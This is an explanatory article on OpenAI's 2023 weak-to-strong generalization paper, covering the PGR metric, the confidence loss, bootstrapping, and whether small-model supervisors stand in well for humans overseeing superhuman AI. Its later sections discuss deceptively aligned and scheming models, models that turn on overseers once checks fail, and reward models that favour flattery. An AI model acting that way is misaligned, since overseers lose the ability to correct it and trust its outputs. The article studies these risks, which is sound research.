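# Weak-to-strong generalization as an analogy for supervising superhuman AI

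## The problem of weak supervisors and the 2023 experiment

When researchers train a capable language model on answers from a much less capable one, the capable model usually becomes more accurate than its teacher. This is called weak-to-strong generalization. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reported this result from experiments at OpenAI and offered them as an analogy for human oversight of AI. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that surpass them, and a small model teaching a large one is in a roughly similar position today. Experiments can settle whether a strong model can exceed a weak teacher, but whether the result carries over to human oversight depends on how closely a small model resembles a person.

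### Training that depends on human judgement

Developers build a chat assistant in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It gains a lot of knowledge this way but is not yet very useful for answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governorship of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. This further training, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, is called finetuning.

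The best-known way to train a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first finetune the model to follow instructions. They then ask people which answers they prefer, and use those choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will like better. Finally, they train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert describes RLHF as only one part of the process by 2026. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check. When a program can't check the answer, the training signal still comes from somebody's opinion of the output.

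The arrangement works as long as the people can tell good output from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. If developers trained a reward model on those reviewers' judgments, nobody could say how it would behave on code the reviewers had failed to understand. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), unreliable feedback is likely to reward whatever looks good on the surface, including misleading information and flattery.

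Some of this had already happened with ordinary systems. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to criticise other models' answers. The critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless".

### The superalignment problem

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The superalignment problem is how people, as weak supervisors, can control a system much smarter than they are. The name comes from a team that OpenAI set up in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the problem and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. It also wrote that existing techniques, including RLHF, "will not scale to superintelligence" because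 they rely on people's ability to supervise. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work later told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to the promised computing power. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

The weak-to-strong paper, the team's first, came out on 14 December 2023. Twelve people wrote it: the team's two leaders, Sutskever and Leike, together with Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Bowen Baker, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Leo Gao, Manas Joglekar, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeff Wu.

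In 2023 researchers had no broadly superhuman model to experiment on. Even if they had, they would not have known how to measure its alignment, because measuring it requires the very judgement that people would lack, as Collin Burns pointed out in a talk on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* a few days before the paper's publication. Earlier work had therefore taken two approaches. Some researchers studied the future problem directly, but with theory and toy examples. Others ran real experiments on people supervising existing models, but those people could mostly still follow what the models were doing. Burns and his co-authors wanted an experiment they could run immediately, with a supervisor weaker than the model it supervised.

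The problem has since become more immediate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems match or exceed experts on standardised tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects, but still fail at some basic tasks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere write that oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement" and that the human is fast becoming the weak link.

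### Three steps

The 2023 experiment replaced the human supervisor with a small model. Suppose the task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a science question is right, and the researchers have a few thousand questions with known answers.

1. They split the items into two halves and finetune a small pretrained model on the first half, using the correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels the second half, which it has not seen, and gets some of the items wrong. Its predictions are the weak labels.
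2. They finetune a large pretrained model on the second half, with the weak labels in place of the correct ones. This is the strong student. When the researchers do nothing more than this, they call it naive finetuning.
3. They finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when nothing holds it back.

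Burns and colleagues then tested all three models on new items with known answers. In the analogy, the weak supervisor plays the human and the strong student plays the superhuman AI. The third model, the ceiling, has no counterpart in the real problem, because nobody would have correct labels for work that people cannot evaluate. Burns and colleagues used such labels to measure results, which someone supervising an actual superhuman system could not do. At the talk, an audience member asked how anyone could then tell whether a model had generalized as its supervisors intended. Burns left most of the answer to future work, but he suggested checking whether the training allows several generalizations that make very different predictions, in which case people should probably not trust the one they got.

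The weak supervisor in the language-model experiments came from the GPT-4 family, though many accounts identify it as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The team often describes it as a "GPT-2-level" model, and The Decoder, a news site, ran its account under the heading "GPT-2 monitors GPT-4". Burns himself referred to GPT-2 in his talk before correcting this to a model at GPT-2's level. The team used a series of models of different sizes, with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4, and a footnote to the paper states that the series excludes GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The computing used to pretrain the models spanned seven orders of magnitude. Supervisor and student had thus learned from the same text and differed mainly in scale, which makes for a clean experiment, though the gap between a person and a machine is presumably of a different kind.

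### Copying or eliciting

The student is trained to match the weak labels, errors included, so one might expect it to learn to reproduce those errors. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, naive finetuning should make the student imitate its teacher perfectly and therefore perform exactly as well.

Pretraining gives some reason to hope that a strong model will do better than copy a weak supervisor's mistakes. A large model that can write complicated code has probably already learned something about whether code does what the user asked for. The supervisor then only has to indicate which part of what the model already knows is wanted, and labels that are right most of the time might be enough for that. Burns and his coauthors call this elicitation. If it works, the student picks up the intent behind the labels and applies its greater ability to the hard cases, including those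 the supervisor got wrong. Burns told his audience that he had conflicting intuitions and found it "extremely unclear" what to expect by default.

### Measuring the gap

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined a quantity they called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Each term is a test score, usually accuracy. The denominator is the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the strong ceiling, and the numerator is how much of that gap the student closes. A PGR of 0 means the student scored the same as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

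An experiment with images shows how the measure works. The task was to sort photographs into categories on ImageNet, a standard test. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The strong students used DINO, a family of vision models that learn from images without labels, so they had not seen the right answers in pretraining, as the models in the language experiments might have. The team left the DINO models unchanged, trained a simple linear classifier on top of each with AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images, and tested on another 10,000.

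| Student | Weak supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The ViT-B/8 student's PGR is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or 7.6 points recovered out of 18.3, which is 41.5%. The ResNet-50 student recovered only 4.1 points, but its gap was only 7.1, so its PGR is higher, at nearly 58%.

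The ViT-B/8 student is 3.5 points more accurate than the other student but has a lower PGR, because its ceiling is much higher and it leaves more of its ability unused. Accuracy measures how good the resulting classifier is, while PGR measures how much of a model's potential the weak labels brought out. Either figure alone can easily mislead readers, particularly in comparisons between students of different sizes.

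Later researchers found other limits to PGR. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) pointed out that PGR becomes meaningless when the weak model scores above the supposed ceiling, and it reported accuracy beside PGR throughout its results. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), a follow-up on reasoning problems, found that differences in PGR between weak models offered no meaningful insight. PGR is also sensitive to noise when its denominator, the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, is small. If that gap is two points, half a point of noise moves PGR by 25 percentage points.

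### Naive finetuning in three settings

The main experiments covered language tasks, chess puzzles and the reward modelling behind ChatGPT. The student beat its supervisor in nearly every pairing that Burns and colleagues tried, though the margin varied widely.

For the language tasks, the team took 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and logical inference between sentences, and turned each into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice item became several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer to accept or reject. They balanced the two classes so that guessing would score 50%. The weak labels were probabilities, so the student was trained on the supervisor's confidence as well as its answers.

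Results here were the most encouraging. Even with very weak supervisors and students many orders of magnitude larger in compute, the median PGR across tasks stayed above 20%, and the smallest supervisor paired with the largest student gave about 25%. PGR rose with the size of both supervisor and student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the performance gap. The upward trend with student size matters for the analogy because, in the future problem, students keep growing while the human supervisor stays the same.

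The chess puzzles come from the website lichess.org. Each one gives a position as the list of moves that led to it, and the model has to write out the best next move. Since the model isn't choosing between two answers, random guessing wouldn't score 50%. The team used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisors, another 50,000 for the weak labels and 5,000 for testing.

On the chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the reverse of the pattern in the language tasks. The GPT-4 family's pretraining data included chess games, and the models could attempt the puzzles without finetuning. In some cases, a student finetuned with a much weaker supervisor did worse than the same model without finetuning. Outperforming the supervisor is therefore a modest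 standard, since a student can meet it even when the training has made it worse.

The third task, reward modelling, comes from RLHF. Given a conversation and two possible replies, the model predicts which reply a human labeller preferred. It gives each reply a score *r*, and its predicted probability that the labeller preferred the second reply is σ(*r*₂ − *r*₁), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The data came from OpenAI's own training of ChatGPT's reward models. A small model learned from half of the human comparisons and then labelled the other half for the student. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the human labeller's choice.

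Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues did not know why students had done so much better on the language tasks and listed the difference among their open questions.

Burns and colleagues concluded that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work", and that aligning such models would take qualitatively new techniques. The abstract used the wording "may scale poorly", and they changed the main text to "may" as well in the version for the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. "May" fits the evidence better. Reward modelling is the only one of the three settings that belongs to RLHF, and the team measured the reward models' accuracy without training an assistant against them. The experiment therefore doesn't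 show how an assistant would behave if its reward model had recovered a tenth of the gap. Applying the results to human supervision also relies on an analogy in which the team saw important gaps. And the figures describe naive finetuning alone. When the team added a training term that let the student keep its confident answers where they conflicted with the supervisor's labels, the share of the gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the same smallest supervisor and largest student.

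## Methods that improved the student: confidence loss, bootstrapping and extra finetuning

Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which makes the student's own answer part of the training target. Passing labels up a chain of models also helped on chess, and first training the student on conversations without ratings helped with reward models.

### How the confidence loss works

During training, a model adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from their targets. For yes-or-no questions the usual loss is cross-entropy, written CE. If the model gives "yes" a probability *f* and the target is *y*, then

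CE(f, y) = −y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f)

This is lowest when *f* equals *y*. In naive finetuning, *y* is the weak label. The confidence loss combines two cross-entropies:

L = (1 − α)·CE(f, f_w) + α·CE(f, f̂_t)

- f is the student's prediction, its probability that the answer is yes.
- f_w is the weak label, the supervisor's probability for the same item.
- f̂_t is the student's prediction rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold t, and to 0 otherwise.
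- α is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the student's own rounded answer counts.

The two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy with the target (1 − α)·f_w + α·f̂_t, which is a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's own rounded answer.

The team set the threshold t separately for each training batch of 32 examples so that exactly half of the student's predictions were above it, rather than fixing it at 0.5. A prediction of 0.6 therefore becomes a 0 if at least half the batch scored higher. The weight α rises linearly from zero over the first 20% of training, then stays at its maximum, which was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The slow start presumably gives the student time to learn the task from the weak labels before its own answers are worth reinforcing.

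Suppose the supervisor gives an item a probability of 0.3, so it leans towards no. The student's prediction is 0.8, which is above the threshold, and α has reached 0.75. The target is then

0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825

Naive finetuning would pull the student from 0.8 down towards 0.3 and reverse its answer. With the confidence loss, the target is 0.825, slightly above the student's current prediction. The pull on the student's score is proportional to the distance between prediction and target, so the confidence loss replaces a downward pull of 0.5 with an upward pull of 0.025.

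If the supervisor was wrong about this item, the student has kept a correct answer that naive finetuning would have weakened. If the right answer was no, the target is still 0.825, because the calculation doesn't use the correct answer, and training strengthens the student's mistake. Even a weak label of 0 would only lower the target to 0.75, the minimum while the student's prediction remains above the threshold. The supervisor can still correct the student early in training, when α is small, or indirectly, through training on other items.

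The method assumes that when a strong student confidently disagrees with a weak supervisor, the student is usually right. That seems reasonable for science questions, but it is riskier when the supervisor is supposed to convey something the student doesn't already know, such as how people want an answer written. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) found a problem of this kind. The researchers could not train OpenAI's models with a custom loss, so as a substitute they gave each training question two answers, one from the weak teacher and one from the strong model. The student became more accurate but picked up less of the style that the teacher was meant to pass on.

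### Where it helped and where it failed

On the language tasks, the confidence loss brought a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor close to the performance of GPT-3.5. In his talk, Burns said the supervisor had about 60% accuracy and the student more than 80%. He said the loss helped on roughly three quarters of the tasks. On many of them the student recovered nearly the whole gap, even with the smallest supervisors.

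Burns and colleagues chose the settings on smaller models and eight of the datasets, and held out the full GPT-4 model and about half of the tasks throughout the project. This makes it somewhat less likely that tuning explains the results, although the researchers checked results against correct labels many times while developing their methods.

The confidence loss helped most when the gap between supervisor and student was large. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than naive finetuning. It also had little effect or hurt performance on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels.

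Another weakness is that the threshold rule assumes half the answers are yes. This was true in these experiments because the team had balanced the datasets. The rule made little difference for most pairs of models, but it helped significantly in a few settings. Confidence losses gave negative results when the classes were very unequal or the team left out the balancing. For unbalanced data, the paper recommends estimating the share of yes answers from the supervisor's predictions. A classifier for dangerous behaviour would probably need this, since dangerous outputs should be rare, but the estimate would depend on a supervisor who may not recognise them.

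The code that Burns and colleagues released estimates the share from the weak labels. Its defaults also differ from the paper's, with α climbing to only 0.05 over the first tenth of training and then jumping to 0.5. According to the code's notes, its settings don't exactly match the paper's, so anyone who runs it unchanged is testing a somewhat different method.

Outside tests on smaller models showed much weaker effects. The research group EleutherAI used the half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 8B. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI roughly estimated that this pair falls in a size range where OpenAI's charts also show little effect. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reported a slight improvement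 with GPT-2 series models, with α set to only 0.2 because the extra term was unstable in small batches. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, but they don't cover a gap like the one between a GPT-2-level model and GPT-4, where the loss did best.

### How much students copied

Burns and colleagues designed the loss to stop the student from copying its supervisor's mistakes. To check whether it did, they first measured students' accuracy against the correct labels throughout training. When supervisor and student were close in size, accuracy usually kept rising to the end. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had finished a single pass through the training data (one epoch).

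These students seem to have learned the pattern of the supervisor's errors, which they then repeated on new items. Overfitting usually means that a model has memorised its training examples, typically over several passes, but memorisation is an unlikely explanation here because the students had seen each example at most once when their accuracy began to fall.

To measure how much this hurt performance, the team found the point in training when each student scored highest against the correct labels. On the language tasks, stopping there gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. On reward modelling, the difference was around 5 points. These figures may be slightly too high because they are based on the highest of a series of noisy measurements.

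In the main language experiments, the team stopped training early, at the point where the student best matched held-out weak labels, which requires no correct labels. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, this stopping point fell about 15 points of PGR short of the best possible one under naive finetuning, but only about 5 points short with the confidence loss.

The team also measured agreement, the share of test items on which student and supervisor give the same answer. If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 items and the student agrees with it on 85, at most 70 of those shared answers can be correct, so the student shares at least 15 of the supervisor's mistakes. Under naive finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, in all three settings and at every model size, so students were copying some errors. The confidence loss reduced agreement,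 mainly on items where the supervisor was wrong. In a few of the cases where the loss worked best, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched its supervisor.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. This surprised the team, because a larger model has more capacity to fit wrong labels. The pattern appeared on all three kinds of task, and on the language tasks it was strongest on the items the supervisor got wrong. Accuracy still falls during training when the gap between supervisor and student is large, but a large student can lose some of its early gains and still end up copying fewer errors than a small one. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. If so, the good results are partly due to the kind of mistakes small models make.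 The confidence loss helped far less when the team made the supervisor's answers trivial to copy.

General-purpose remedies for overfitting did not have the same effect. The team tried using stronger weight decay and dropout, limiting how much finetuning could change the student, averaging the student's parameters over training, adding random noise to the weak labels, and having the student rephrase questions and answer them consistently. None of these gave a clear improvement. Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they reached 70% to 80%. The team hadn't tuned these alternatives carefully, so some may work better than they appeared to. Still, the results suggest that restraining the student is not enough alone, and that much of the benefit came from using the student's own predictions.

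### Bootstrapping on chess

The idea of bootstrapping predates the experiment. People would align a model only slightly smarter than themselves, use it to help align a smarter one, and repeat the process. In the experiment, a weak model labels data for a somewhat larger model, which then labels new data for an even larger one.

Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping on chess puzzles, with two intermediate models between the weak supervisor and the final student. This made three rounds of training, in which each model learned from labels produced by the one before it. Each round used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles, so no model labelled puzzles it had trained on.

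Chess was a natural place to try bootstrapping, because naive finetuning had worked much better there across small gaps than across large ones. An invented example shows why several short steps could do better than one long one. Say the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, and three larger models would solve 40%, 60% and 80% if they trained on correct answers. If each model supervises the next, and each student recovers 40% of the gap between its supervisor's score and the score it would reach with correct answers, the students solve 28%, about 41% and about 56%. If the original supervisor trains the largest model directly and only 5% of the gap is recovered, that model solves 23%.

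The example optimistically assumes that each step goes equally well, even though the intermediate models learned from flawed labels. The actual experiment still went in the same direction. As students got larger, accuracy levelled off with naive finetuning but kept rising with bootstrapping, which helped the largest students most.

The improvement is relative to naive finetuning, which is a low baseline in chess because it left some students worse than the same model without finetuning. In those cases, a better training method first has to recover the performance lost to the weak labels.

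In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. In the conference version of the paper, Burns and colleagues conjecture that shorter steps had little to fix, because the share of the gap recovered on those tasks stayed roughly constant or even rose as the gap widened. They also raise the possibility of model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get worse over successive rounds. A chain of three steps is too short to reveal much about that, and a chain reaching far beyond human ability might need many more.

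Two later experiments with different models also had mixed results. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) found that a single intermediate model could improve generalization when the final student was the open model Mistral-7B. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* placed GPT-3.5 Turbo between a weak teacher and GPT-4o mini. With the intermediate model, the student lost somewhat less accuracy from learning from a weak teacher, but it still lost too much of its ability.

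### Extra finetuning for reward models

One possible reason naive finetuning did poorly on reward modelling is that a pretrained model doesn't prominently represent what makes one chat answer better than another. Burns and colleagues say such a task lacks salience. If the weak labels only elicit what the student has already learned, they should work better when the task is more salient.

Developers can increase salience without any labels. Earlier research found that a language model trained only to predict the text of online reviews learns to represent whether a review is positive or negative. Burns and colleagues applied the same idea to their reward-modelling data. Before giving the student any weak labels, they finetuned it to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate answers, a step they call generative finetuning. They discarded the human preferences and kept both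 good and bad answers, so the student should not have learned from this step which answers people preferred.

The extra step also improved models trained on the correct preferences, which raised the strong ceiling. Using the old ceiling would have exaggerated the students' progress, so the team compared them with a ceiling model that had gone through the same step. Against this ceiling, PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. It also rose when the team gave the extra step to the weak supervisors as well.

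Also using the correct labels to decide when to stop training raised PGR to about 30% to 40%, comparable to some of the results on language tasks and chess. The supervisor is supposed to lack those labels, so this is not a usable method and shows only how much a better stopping rule might add.

Even without early stopping, part of the gain may come from the data. People or stronger models wrote some of the candidate answers, so the student may have learned from examples of good work during finetuning that was meant only to expose it to the text. Burns and his coauthors acknowledge this and suggest that future work collect the answers only from weaker models.

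Finetuning on the weak labels can also make a task more salient to the student. Burns and colleagues tested this on a group of language tasks using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations while the model itself stays unchanged. With correct labels, a probe on the original pretrained model averaged 72% accuracy, while finetuning the whole model gave 82%. When they first finetuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%, noticeably better than the naive student's own answers. So the activations of a student trained on flawed labels can represent the task better than its answers do. Training the probe required correct labels, and the team proposed looking for ways to recover this representation without them.

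### No general method

None of these methods worked consistently across language tasks, chess and reward modelling, so Burns and colleagues presented them as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them. The confidence loss relies on balanced yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't carry over directly to writing out a chess move. The team tested generative finetuning only on reward models, and Burns told an audience that reward modelling, which he thought arguably mattered more than the language tasks, remained unsolved. The team knew which method suited which task because it could score the results against correct labels. EleutherAI, whose own results were uneven, concluded that people supervising a superhuman model would need a check more reliable than ordinary human judgement to find out whether a method had worked. Tuning the methods is also slow. Two researchers at Anthropic later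 spent seven days on four of the most promising ones, using small Qwen models, and recovered 23% of the gap.

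## Does the experiment resemble humans supervising superhuman AI?

Better training methods help human oversight only if results with small supervisors carry over to people. The argument that they do has three premises:

1. A superhuman model will already represent the concepts people care about, such as whether a statement is true or an action is safe.
2. Imperfect labels can point the model to those concepts.
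3. People's mistakes resemble a small model's mistakes closely enough for the same methods to work.

If all three premises hold, people could train a superhuman model on their own flawed judgements and get better judgements from it. The 2023 experiments mainly support the second premise, since a GPT-2-level supervisor brought out much of what GPT-4 knew on the language tasks. They provide less evidence for the first, which concerns models more capable than any the team had, and for the third, because no person acted as the weak supervisor.

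### Where it fits in the alignment plan

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues adopted a plan for aligning superintelligence indirectly, which Leike and Sutskever had published earlier in 2023. Developers would first use whatever methods worked best, including weak-to-strong training, to align a model capable of automating alignment research. They would then test it with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). Finally, they would give it a lot of computing power to work out how to align much smarter models. The team expected even the first of these automated researchers to be superhuman in important respects.

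Weak-to-strong training would supply judgements that people cannot make reliably, such as whether code contains a backdoor. Ideally, the trained model would be robust enough to serve as a reward model for training other systems. If not, people could still use it to answer individual questions.

Burns and colleagues listed six assumptions behind the plan, and wrote that they did not consider them necessarily valid by default:

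- Pretrained models are intelligent but lack long-term goals, so they are not deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims.
- The concepts that people elicit stay reliable when developers optimise other models against them, or need to withstand only a little optimisation.
- Concepts such as honesty come naturally to the model, and it extends them to difficult cases in a way people would endorse if they understood what it understands.
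- Takeoff, the transition to superintelligence, is gradual enough for people to make use of somewhat superhuman models first.
- Moderately superhuman models can solve the rest of the problem. The supervisor might then have to bridge a gap of, say, four orders of magnitude in effective compute, a factor of 10,000.
- Researchers can align the automated researcher without first settling hard philosophical questions about human values.

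### Copying human errors

A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if it learns from as much human text as today's models do. When people train it on their judgements, it may simply learn to predict those judgements, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency. Their student models had no comparable training in predicting small models, so the experiment may understate the problem.

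The team investigated this with artificial weak labels. In one experiment, they trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could in principle reproduce every one of the supervisor's answers. It copied many of the supervisor's errors and scored little better. The team then made new labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random. The student became much more accurate than these labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. When the team added random flips to the original supervisor's labels, the student filtered out the flips but kept the systematic mistakes, recovering roughly the supervisor's original accuracy.

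They found the same sensitivity on the language datasets. They kept the number of wrong labels fixed but varied which questions were mislabeled: random ones, the longest or shortest ones, or those on which the strong ceiling model was least sure or most confidently right. PGR varied widely across these versions. When the errors fell on the longest questions, an easy pattern to learn, the student learned them much faster than it learned a small model's errors.

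In the most extreme test, the team ended each prompt by stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct and asking what the student thought. The student could therefore match its training labels by copying the supervisor's opinion from the prompt.

| Training method | Average PGR, original tasks | Average PGR, verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
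| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average had a spread of ±0.108, so the average is not clearly different from zero.

A real superhuman model would have to infer what its supervisor thinks, so human supervision should be less extreme than this. But the better a model gets at predicting people, the closer it comes to knowing their verdict. Nobody has measured where people would fall between the two columns of the table. A November 2025 Alignment Forum post argued that weak-to-strong generalization should fail when the student is very strong and the teacher very weak, because the student will eventually be able to learn the teacher's errors. In the 2023 experiments, larger students instead copied fewer errors, but that trend was observed in one family of models with fairly small training sets.

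Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the model that best predicts their ratings will also predict their errors. A system that maximises those ratings will then favour the cases people get wrong. A comment under *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a LessWrong dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, quotes this argument.

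The optimist in the dialogue cites an experiment on handwritten digits in which a network trained with twenty noisy labels for every correct one still did well, as long as the correct label was slightly more common than the most common wrong one. Human feedback may not meet that condition. If reviewers usually prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, the wrong label is the most common, and collecting more of their ratings only makes the error easier to learn. This makes the third premise the weakest of the three, because it requires human errors to be hard for a superhuman model to predict, and there is little reason to expect that.

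### Knowledge absorbed from human text

The student models were pretrained on a great deal of human writing, which very likely included science questions similar to the ones in the tests. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. A superhuman model may acquire its most advanced knowledge without human demonstrations, for instance through trial and error, and that knowledge might be harder to elicit.

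Some of the results suggest that elicitation was easy. On many of seven language tasks, showing the largest models five solved examples in the prompt worked about as well as finetuning them on correct labels. A commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI Superalignment weak-to-strong generalization* concluded that leakage accounted for much of the result and that the weak supervisor was only bringing out knowledge the model already had. Bringing out existing knowledge was the aim, but it is a problem that people had already written most of this knowledge down. Elicitation wasn't trivial, though, since five examples with weak labels worked less well than five with correct ones.

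The ImageNet experiment partly addresses this concern, because its students were pretrained without labels and still recovered about half the gap. Weak labels can therefore elicit knowledge that a model learned on its own. But people are good at recognising what is in a photograph, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether weak labels can elicit knowledge that people lack.

AI systems have since produced mathematics that no human had found, so they can't have copied it from human text. But people can check a proof, with a computer if necessary, so developers can reward a model only for correct proofs, which amounts to training on correct labels. These results show that training can take a model beyond what people know when somebody can verify the answers, but weak-to-strong training is meant for cases where nobody can do so.

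Burns and colleagues suggested checking the analogy by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models. The 2023 experiments included nothing comparable. Such a test would address imitation saliency by replacing a small model's errors with human ones, but the strongest models would still have been trained on what adults wrote about the same questions.

### Measuring success without correct labels

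Real oversight lacks correct labels. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a blog post on the paper, Leike wrote that people who apply the method to tasks they can't evaluate are taking a "leap of faith on generalization", however well it has worked elsewhere.

In *Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), Ansh Radhakrishnan suggested that developers could train a model with strong supervision on subjects that may be as hard as alignment research but easier to evaluate, and hope that its good behaviour carries over to alignment research. Radhakrishnan's tentative example of such a subject is the design of secure cryptographic protocols. The model would have to generalize from one subject to another, which Radhakrishnan thinks is probably easier than generalizing from easy problems to hard ones. Developers could also use such subjects to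 test an oversight method on the same model they plan to deploy, by withholding the correct answers during training and scoring the model against them afterwards.

This works only if a suitable neighbouring subject exists. A LessWrong commenter argued that, contrary to the team's assumption, an automated alignment researcher would probably have to solve philosophical problems, and doubted that anyone would know whether it had succeeded. Another replied that people might use such a system only for uncontroversial goals such as extending life. That would avoid some disputes about values, but people would still have to establish that the system was safe. In 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems could already make progress on alignment problems whose outcomes can be graded, and that the main bottleneck was designing good evaluations.

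### Capabilities and goals

In the 2023 experiments, the student does well when it departs from its supervisor's wrong labels. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post of the paper by Burns and colleagues found this a confusing model of alignment, because people who train a superintelligence on their preferences might be glad for it to adopt those preferences as they are, rather than replace them with a supposedly correct set. The commenter could see why people would want a model to depart from their labels when they don't understand what they are labelling. But in that case the labels no longer express their preferences, and asking for more of them seems pointless. The commenter suggested training the model to follow instructions on tasks people understand, then telling it in general terms to do a good job and not hurt anyone.

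It is true, as the objection holds, that a model's disagreement with its supervisor can be ambiguous. A science question has a right answer whatever the supervisor thinks, so disagreeing with a wrong label is an improvement. But when the label expresses what somebody wants, a model that disagrees may have understood the person better or may have overruled them. Researchers can use test accuracy to tell which only if they have an independent record of what the person wanted. The suggested alternative also relies on generalization, since a model trained to follow instructions on familiar tasks would have to keep following them on tasks its trainers can't judge. Burns and colleagues included instruction-following among the abilities they hoped to elicit.

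A model that can identify what people want may also not act on it. It could classify statements as honest or dishonest very accurately and still lie when lying served another aim. The plan deals with this by turning the classifier into a reward model and using it to train other systems. That training would also reward outputs that the classifier wrongly approves of. Leike wrote that the team had not yet studied how robust a weakly supervised model would be to that kind of optimisation.

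### Models that know they are in training

The experiment treats the student as a passive learner that fits its labels as well as it can. A more capable model might understand that it is in training and act on that knowledge. Leike expected superhuman models to recognise when people could no longer check their answers, and called this "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us". The plan rules out such behaviour by assuming that pretrained models have no long-term goals. That is plausible for the models in the 2023 experiments, but the accuracy figures can't confirm it, since a deceptive model could also score well.

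Radhakrishnan proposed evaluating methods separately for models that scheme, meaning they secretly work against their overseers, and models that don't. If the model isn't scheming, researchers can use experiments like the one from 2023. To prepare for scheming, a red team would produce versions of the model that try to undermine the method, and a blue team would have to show that the method still works.

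This second test may be too harsh on methods that examine a model's internal workings, because the red team could alter those workings in ways a scheming model probably couldn't. Even so, Radhakrishnan saw no clear way to become confident that weak-to-strong methods would work on a scheming model. A commenter on the post predicted that no such method would pass the adversarial test, but that some forms of scalable oversight would. In 2024, *Super(ficial)-alignment* reported initial tests of a related worry, that a student might misbehave specifically in areas its supervisor knows nothing about.

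### Combining the method with better supervision

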